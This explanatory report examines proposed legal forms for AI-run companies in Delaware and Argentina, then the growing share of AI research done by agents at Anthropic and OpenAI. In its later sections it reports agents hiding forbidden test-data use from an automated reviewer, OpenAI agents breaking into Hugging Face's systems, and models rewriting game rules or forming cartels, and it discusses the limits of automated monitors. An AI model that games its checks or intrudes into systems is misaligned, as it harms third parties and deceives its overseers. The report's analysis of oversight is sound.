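Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted it but thought the consequences would be bad. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because a company can move its registration to a more permissive place.

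*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) builds on a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company alone. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that turns laws into instructions for AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They conclude that a ban would fail and that states should give companies run by AI agents a legal form. That conclusion doesn't follow from the loophole, because a legislature that can create a new kind of company can also require every company to have a human member.

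Arbel, Salib and Goldstein make a better argument for such companies in *How to Count AIs*. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, so a person defrauded by an AI agent may be unable to find out which copy did it or who was behind it. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, so the victim could sue it. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein also expect the agents to guard the company's property, so that fines would influence their behaviour. A public register would be enough to identify the company. But fines will only work on agents that care about the company's money, and Andon Labs' agents sometimes gave company money away.

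### The Delaware draft

In July 2025 Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution to develop a testing programme for AI (State of Delaware, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Lawmakers return in January 2027, and the bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it includes a tax.

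An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called the member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be "a person or an entity", but two chapters of the draft conflict on this. The company chapter allows a living human being or one of four kinds of Delaware business. The chapter on the testing programme, or "regulatory sandbox", admits only entities organised under Delaware law, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Whoever joins the sandbox must be the AIC's member, and the sandbox chapter takes precedence over the company chapter, so an individual could not be the member during the test but could form an LLC and make that the member.

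The company chapter also provides for the death of an individual member, which would be pointless if the drafters expected only entities as members. They probably included this because they want the chapter to last. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that she hopes to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the test succeeds, according to the news site Spotlight Delaware.

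The agent would manage the company and could decide when to pay profits to the member. This would give it formal authority over the business, which Andon Labs' agents lack.

The member could still retrain the agent, inspect every record and dissolve the company. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that an agent might file lawsuits, but the June text lets only the member start a case to enforce the AIC's rights. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to run the company itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

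The draft also requires the company's owner, called the member, to act with loyalty and care toward the company. The AI agent that manages the company must follow the operating agreement and the statute, but no clause spells out the same duties for it.

### Records, limits and presumed knowledge

The agent must log every action it takes in a signed record. The member must keep the business's records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test. Fasken raises the concern that an agent might alter the evidence officials would use to judge it. A copy of the record outside the agent's control would reduce this risk, but the draft doesn't require one.

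Fasken also describes a requirement to build guardrails into the agent and have it check each action against them before acting. The June text has no such requirement. It limits an AIC mainly through a statement of purpose, which the company files with the state, and a ban on banking. The committee that runs the sandbox could require guardrails as a condition of entry. They would be worth adding if they could block an action, which Knight Capital's limit could not.

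Courts often have to determine what a defendant knew and intended, which is difficult when the defendant is software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could foresee.

For a language model trained on much of the internet, the presumption of knowledge could cover almost anything ever published. Anthropic's shop agents, for example, would probably have been presumed to know the law against the onion deal they nearly made. The presumption would make fraud easier to prove against the company, but it doesn't extend to the member, who usually has more money.

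### An accident that costs $5 million

Suppose an AIC has $1 million in cash, no debts and no insurance, and its agent causes $5 million of damage to a neighbouring warehouse. The company pays $1 million, and the question is who bears the other $4 million.

Normally the warehouse's owner is liable for the harm. Under the draft, an AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. Victims can't recover from the member merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred. To be adequately capitalised, the AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and must have enough capital for the kind of work it does. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the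 draft doesn't specify.

The member does become liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. If the AIC had registered as a software business and the member knew the AIC was storing chemicals, the member would owe the $4 million.

If the company had too little capital, the member would lose part of its protection, but the warehouse's owner would still have to persuade a court that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

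Another clause could undo much of this protection. The member has to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $500,000, and after the accident the AIC has $1 million in assets and owes $5 million. It then needs more than $5.5 million in assets. Read literally, the clause requires the member to contribute more than $4.5 million, which would pay the warehouse's owner in full.

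Yet under the draft, a member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being a member. A court could rely on those words to hold that members must add money only for ordinary business losses. Zeberkiewicz compares the AIC to any other LLC and calls the liability shield its main attraction, which suggests he didn't intend owners to pay for every accident. But the clause on creditors is hard to explain if it never helps them. The legislature should settle this before passing the bill, because the two readings differ by $4 million in this example.

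| Case | AIC pays | Member pays | Warehouse owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield holds, and the duty to add capital doesn't cover accidents | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Shield holds, but the duty to add capital covers accidents | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Exception applies, and the member can pay | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Exception applies, but the member has only $200,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | $3.8 million |

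The last case matters because every member in the sandbox would be an entity, and most entities have limited liability of their own. Applicants must prove they are adequately capitalised, but the definition is written for AICs, so it's unclear how much money a member would need.

An ordinary LLC with $1 million couldn't cover the warehouse owner's full loss either. But a human manager who carelessly caused the damage would be personally liable for it, and an AI agent has nothing to pay with. The draft preserves liability for a member's own conduct, so the warehouse's owner could still argue that the member was careless in choosing or training the agent. He might also sue the agent's developer.

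### Inside the sandbox

A committee of ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. The governor or the Secretary of State would appoint six of the others and could remove them at will. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on each application.

Applicants may ask for exemptions from particular state laws, regulations and licensing rules. An AIC could ask to do work that Delaware reserves for licensed people, but the agency that enforces the rule could veto the exemption. Criminal law, consumer protection law and claims for damages would still apply to participants. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz replied "fair enough" and said he didn't think a company would do that. Two members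 of the state's AI committee couldn't foresee which exemptions companies would want, which makes it hard for legislators to judge the power they would hand over.

Supporters of the draft rarely mention that an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals. Read literally, this would rule out a shop like Andon Market, whose customers are individuals. It would also keep the early risks mostly among businesses. The AIC must warn those businesses that it is part of a temporary test and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. But the owner of the warehouse next door would get no warning if they had never dealt with the AIC.

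The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. Like Utah's pilot, a trial of this size could miss rare disasters. If 20 AICs each operated for two years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the probability of no serious accident would be 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent.

Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez would have a great deal of control over the test. She, or someone she designates, could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion that it had broken the law or was about to. The participant could appeal to the committee, which she chairs. The committee's decisions on appeals and admissions would be final, and courts could not review them.

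Fast shutdown powers make sense for software that can do harm quickly, and applicants must swear they can terminate their agent. Blocking court review is harder to justify, since a court could review a shutdown afterwards without delaying it. The public would also struggle to check the committee's work, because records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though the committee would have to publish a final report.

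### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a broader change in a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as a company of any type covered by the bill that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company would be liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause.

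According to Newstream's *Filozof Harari se pustil do Mileie. Nelidské korporace mohou přinést zlo, varuje*, President Javier Milei called these businesses "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* and wrote that people could be shareholders but didn't have to be. This is more radical than the quoted part of Article 14, which removes the need for workers but doesn't mention removing shareholders.

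A factory with no employees can still pay dividends to a retired couple in Córdoba, but a company with no human shareholders, direct or indirect, could keep its profits and use them to expand, much like Bayern's LLC without a member. Delaware's draft prevents this by requiring a member and barring one AIC from being the member of another.

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original bill would also have allowed boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. As in Delaware, the company, not the software, would be the legal person.

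Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee took it up again in August and heard from lawyers on both sides. Some of the strongest opposition had little to do with AI. Provincial officials objected that the bill would take over powers that belong to the provinces (El Día Online, *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*).

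Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced in August that the bloc would seek to require automated companies to have responsible humans. iProfesional reported that the bill was still in the Senate in early October. If Bullrich's amendment passes, Argentina's automated company could have more human responsibility than Delaware's AIC, despite what Milei wrote.

### Milei and Harari on punishment

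Milei argued that AI agents must use independent judgement in unpredictable conditions to be useful, and that this creates real risks. He therefore said that companies run by AI agents could not exist without limited liability. He also promised to keep AI free of premature regulation.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper in June 2026. He acknowledged that limited liability helped create modern capitalism, but pointed out that it also produced companies that ruled colonies. In El Litoral's *Milei y un intercambio directó sobre IA con un historiador*, he warns that Milei risks turning Buenos Aires into a new Batavia, the Dutch East India Company's capital in Asia, instead of the new Amsterdam he hopes for.

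Harari's main argument is that an AI agent, unlike a human director, can't be sent to prison for breaking the law. In a later interview with *The Economist*, reported in Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, he added that a human chief executive worries about bankruptcy but also has children and a private life to lose.

Suppose a company with $1 million can try an illegal scheme that has an 80 per cent chance of earning $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of causing $5 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the scheme would lose $200,000 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). With limited liability the company can lose only its $1 million, so the scheme earns $600,000 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). The risk of prison may deter a human manager, since most of that money goes to the owners, but an AI agent that aims only to maximise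 the company's money would go ahead.

Some AI agents have broader aims, as Luna did, and developers train models to refuse illegal requests. But Harari also cited studies in which advanced models changed the rules of a game when they were about to lose, and some models in Andon Labs' simulations formed cartels. Lawmakers can't assume that an agent's training will replace the threat of prison as a safeguard against lawbreaking.

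Milei's argument about risk also supports the case against a liability shield. If nobody can predict what an agent will do, its owner needs a strong reason to choose it carefully and watch it, and a shield weakens that reason. Compulsory insurance would address his concern better. It would cap an owner's losses while still paying victims, and dangerous agents would cost more to insure.

Harari called legal personality a master key that would admit AI to the financial, economic and political systems. He asked what would happen if AI ran a country's richest company and the company donated to politicians in return for more rights for AI. Today's agents have managed nothing close to this, and a country can ban political donations by companies. But the scenario is a good argument against companies without human owners, because nobody would have the power to replace the agent or wind up the business.

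Milei thanked Harari on X for joining the debate. Milei replied that people had always used fictions to organise their work together and benefit from technology, El Litoral reported. That is true of companies, but until now people have made the companies' decisions.

### Criticism of the Delaware draft

Several law professors doubt that Delaware needs the AIC. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia thought the state had no overall plan for harm that AI-run companies might cause. Andrew Baker of the University of California expected "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Spotlight Delaware couldn't establish whether any large company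 had asked for the testing programme.

Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Her reply doesn't fit well with Zeberkiewicz's explanation that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Both can be right about parts of the bill, since naming a company as the defendant makes liability clearer and capping what its owner pays reduces it. An A-corp with compulsory insurance would make liability clearer without leaving victims undercompensated.

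Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, argued that AI agents are already trading and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. He cited Morgan Stanley, which he said had given agents access to its stock trading platforms, but the market access rule already makes the broker responsible. His concern applies better to agents whose owners are anonymous, and those owners have little reason to volunteer for a supervised test.

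Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States doesn't accommodate them. Some may, but a supplier in Delaware can refuse to deal with an anonymous company abroad, and might trust an AIC because the state had admitted it.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents about the draft. Comer feared that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, he also suspected "regulatory capture", in which companies with hidden influence over the rules use them to shut out competitors.

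His suspicion has some basis, because the state developed the plan with Norm Ai and has declined to tell WHYY whether it pays the company. Comer asked for records going back to January 2025, including officials' chats with AI systems, and set a deadline of 9 November. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will presumably lose his post in January, and it is unclear whether the next chair will continue the inquiry.

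### Competition for incorporation fees

Delaware has a financial reason to pass such a bill first. It is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, whose taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Fasken notes that Texas and Nevada have been winning companies away from Delaware with laws that favour managers. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

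The investor Mark Cuban made the same point more bluntly in April 2026. He urged a state to let anyone set up a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, writing, "First to market makes a killing." Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's project.

An AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. Delaware would need 20,000 of them to add $20 million, or about 1 per cent, to what it now collects from companies. The sandbox alone is unlikely to raise that much, so the money would come from making AICs permanent and attracting them before other states do. The officials who will judge the experiment therefore have a reason to hope it succeeds.

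People in other states could bear the losses these companies cause. American states generally let a company from one state do business in another, and courts usually apply the law of its home state to decide whether its owners are liable. The Delaware draft has a clause to that effect. If AICs became permanent and one company's agent damaged a warehouse in Ohio, Delaware would collect the tax on the company and the warehouse's owner would bear the loss. LoPucki had this kind of competition in mind when he doubted that any single government could control such companies. For now, the sandbox gives AICs access only to Delaware's market, although the committee could make agreements with regulators elsewhere.

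Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies because so many businesses incorporate there. Delaware's experience is a good reason for it to study such companies, but a weaker reason to offer a liability shield before anyone has shown that businesses need one.

### Laws that keep AI from being a person

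While Delaware prepares to let AI agents run companies, other states are passing laws that deny AI legal personality, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws probably wouldn't stop a company run by an AI agent from doing business, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. The Delaware draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where it refers to the company's manager.

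Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The ban on these roles would be more effective than denying personhood alone, but an AI agent could still hold real authority if a human director approved whatever it proposed.

Courts have dealt with a related question in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because American patent law requires an inventor to be an individual, which the court took to mean a human being. Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine applications in depth.

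Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture made by another of his systems, and he listed the system as the author. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that American copyright law requires a human author. A company can count as the author of work that its employees create, but a person has to create it. The judges didn't decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship himself, because he had raised that argument too late.

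These rulings would limit what an AI-run company could own. An AIC could buy a patent from a human inventor. But if its agent invented a better battery with no human contribution, the company couldn't patent it in the United States, and a competitor who worked out the design could copy it. The AIC could still keep the invention secret, or hire an engineer to do part of the inventing. The law would therefore give a company a reason to employ a person even if its AI agent were the better inventor.

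## AI agents doing research inside AI laboratories

A laboratory needs no licence to let software write its code, design its experiments or analyse the results. The patent rule that an inventor must be human matters little, because a company can keep a better training method secret instead of patenting it. Laboratories can also use their best models before anyone else. People therefore keep their jobs in AI research only as long as managers think they add something. In late 2026 people still added a good deal, mainly by choosing research questions and recognising bad answers. But agents now produce work so much faster than people can check it that human review has become the slowest step, which gives managers a reason to cut it.

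Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. An AI laboratory can act on such a preference without the change in the law that a hospital would need before replacing junior doctors with AI.

### The work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

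Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so close collaboration was still much more common than leading. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. "Leads" therefore excludes finding the problem, and a person can still reject what Claude produces.

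Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Those models may overrate Claude's contribution, and the records may miss work that nobody wrote about. Such errors probably don't completely explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. But the 26 per cent also depends on how the raters divided the work into tasks, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26 per cent of its researchers.

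Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it has not used Claude to shrink its staff.

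More code doesn't mean research is proceeding 45 times as fast. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as building convenient but inessential tools. Anthropic later reported eight times as much merged code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one.

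### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's data suggest that human direction is important. The company sorted agents' tasks by how long they would take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it counts a researcher who typed "try again" the same as one who supplied the idea that made the experiment work. An agent that needs a researcher to supply such ideas can't replace her, even if it saves her time.

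By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were together running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours of running counts as a full workday even if the agent produces nothing useful.

Agents write research code, monitor training runs and give technical help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and people set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

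OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. It would therefore have to do the planning, which OpenAI's agents hardly do now.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Employees' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had based partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the wording of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

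Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data, unreleased models' test scores and staff interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main figures. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and did not think that growth in computing power explained it.

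In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They may have been exaggerating. Even if they were right, the company's models would not necessarily improve that much faster, because researchers might still have to wait for computing time or a colleague's decision.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).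 That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic mainly used the models as assistants. So AI can double the pace of a laboratory while people remain better at some of the most important work.

### Research questions without a score

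*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could handle an entire research project. The agents worked on the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each project used Claude Opus 4.8 and took six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

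Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal when a model was working with unfamiliar data, and when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and received many of the same objections the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

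Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The agents had much less time than the original researchers, but half the budget was left over, so lack of time was probably not their main problem.

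Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to correct faults in small language models, such as deception or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then improve the method or try another.

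The score measured how much of a fault the method had removed. If a model got 60 per cent on a test before training and 80 per cent afterwards, it had closed half of the gap to a perfect result:

(0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several tests, so a method that failed completely on one test scored zero overall.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

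The contest was unequal because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing or improving it, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It still shows why a manager might choose the agents. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding computing power for training. One researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

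The two experiments are consistent if agents are good at searching for a better answer once someone has defined "better", but poor at deciding what would count as an answer. If so, the number of researchers a laboratory needs depends on how much of its work already has a score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows this share for the leading laboratories. Managers can also increase it, because a good test turns an open question into one that agents can work on, although a bad test would lead agents to solve the wrong problem very efficiently.

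### Time horizons and reliability

Forecasts of automated research often rely on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success. The model may finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

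The curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls. For *P* to be 0.8, (*t*/*h*)^*k* must be one quarter, so the 80 per cent horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

A model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can differ widely. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.58. A manager who could tolerate failure half the time could give the model tasks of almost five hours, but one who needed it to succeed four times out of five would have to keep tasks under half an hour or have someone check the longer ones.

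In March 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. The last increase was eightfold, or a doubling every four months. Another year at that rate would bring the task length to 96 hours, which is more than two working weeks. Anthropic therefore thinks that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take people weeks, if the trend continues.

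The newest measurements are less reliable than the older ones. Globaia, a website that charts the trend, gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. METR's set contains few tasks that long. When a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of results. A horizon of 20 hours may then be hard to distinguish from one of 60, and the true value could be higher or lower than the estimate.

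Adding longer tasks would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't make METR's tasks resemble open-ended research. Those tasks have clear criteria for success. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran for days and completed the engineering, but they failed because they chose poor experiments and stuck with them.

### When people become the slowest step

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

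1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. People spend 80 of them writing code and running experiments, and the other 20 reviewing the work and deciding what to do next. If agents make the first part ten times faster, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, so the whole project is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would be only five times faster, because people would still need their 20 hours.

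The table compares the manager's options for speeding it up further.

| Arrangement | Coding and experiments | Human review and decisions | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| Agents work 10 times faster | 8 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours | 3.6 |
| Agents work 20 times faster | 4 hours | 20 hours | 24 hours | 4.2 |
| Agents work 10 times faster, people spend half as long | 8 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours | 5.6 |
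| Agents work 10 times faster, people do nothing | 8 hours | None | 8 hours | 12.5 |

Halving the time spent on human review saves 10 hours, while doubling the agents' speed saves only 4. Before the laboratory used agents, halving review time would have shortened the project by just 10 per cent. As agents get faster, reducing human review saves a larger share of the project's time, even if the reviewers are as useful as before.

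Review also saves time when it catches a mistake. If a missed fault takes 100 hours to repair, cutting 10 hours of review saves time on average only if it raises the chance of missing such a fault by less than 10 percentage points. A careful manager would take this into account, but she has less reason to consider harm to people outside the laboratory, much as the owner of an AI-run company with limited liability has little reason to worry about damage to the warehouse next door.

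He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed this pressure at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

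The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew much faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in the same period of 2026. People left 11 of the 100 unreviewed, and about 99 of the 310. The share that reviewers commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, and they approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

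The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company had new code, generous AI budgets and enthusiastic managers, so He and colleagues consider its productivity gains closer to an upper bound than an average. It sells customer-support software, and an undetected fault could do more harm at a laboratory that is training a powerful model.

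Anthropic's AI agents do more work than its staff could read. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. According to Mint, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Reading the flagged transcripts alone, at five minutes each, would take more than 200 full-time employees.

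The safety of the arrangement depends largely on how good the automated monitors are. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using the test data, so that an automated reviewer would approve their code. The figure does not show how many agents cheated without getting caught. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent also had a manager that ran on the same model as the agent, and it proved a poor check.

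*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration. The number of actions a monitor blocks doesn't measure this, because a low number could mean either that there were few faults or that the monitor missed them. A claims handler's rate of overruling is ambiguous in the same way. A laboratory could test its monitors with planted faults, just as an insurer could test its claims handlers.

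Managers can also decide to slow down for safety. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Without a regulator forcing it to, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

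In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Experiments with other models made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. A rule that requires human review for only the most powerful models might therefore shift research to less powerful ones.

### What the forecasts count as success

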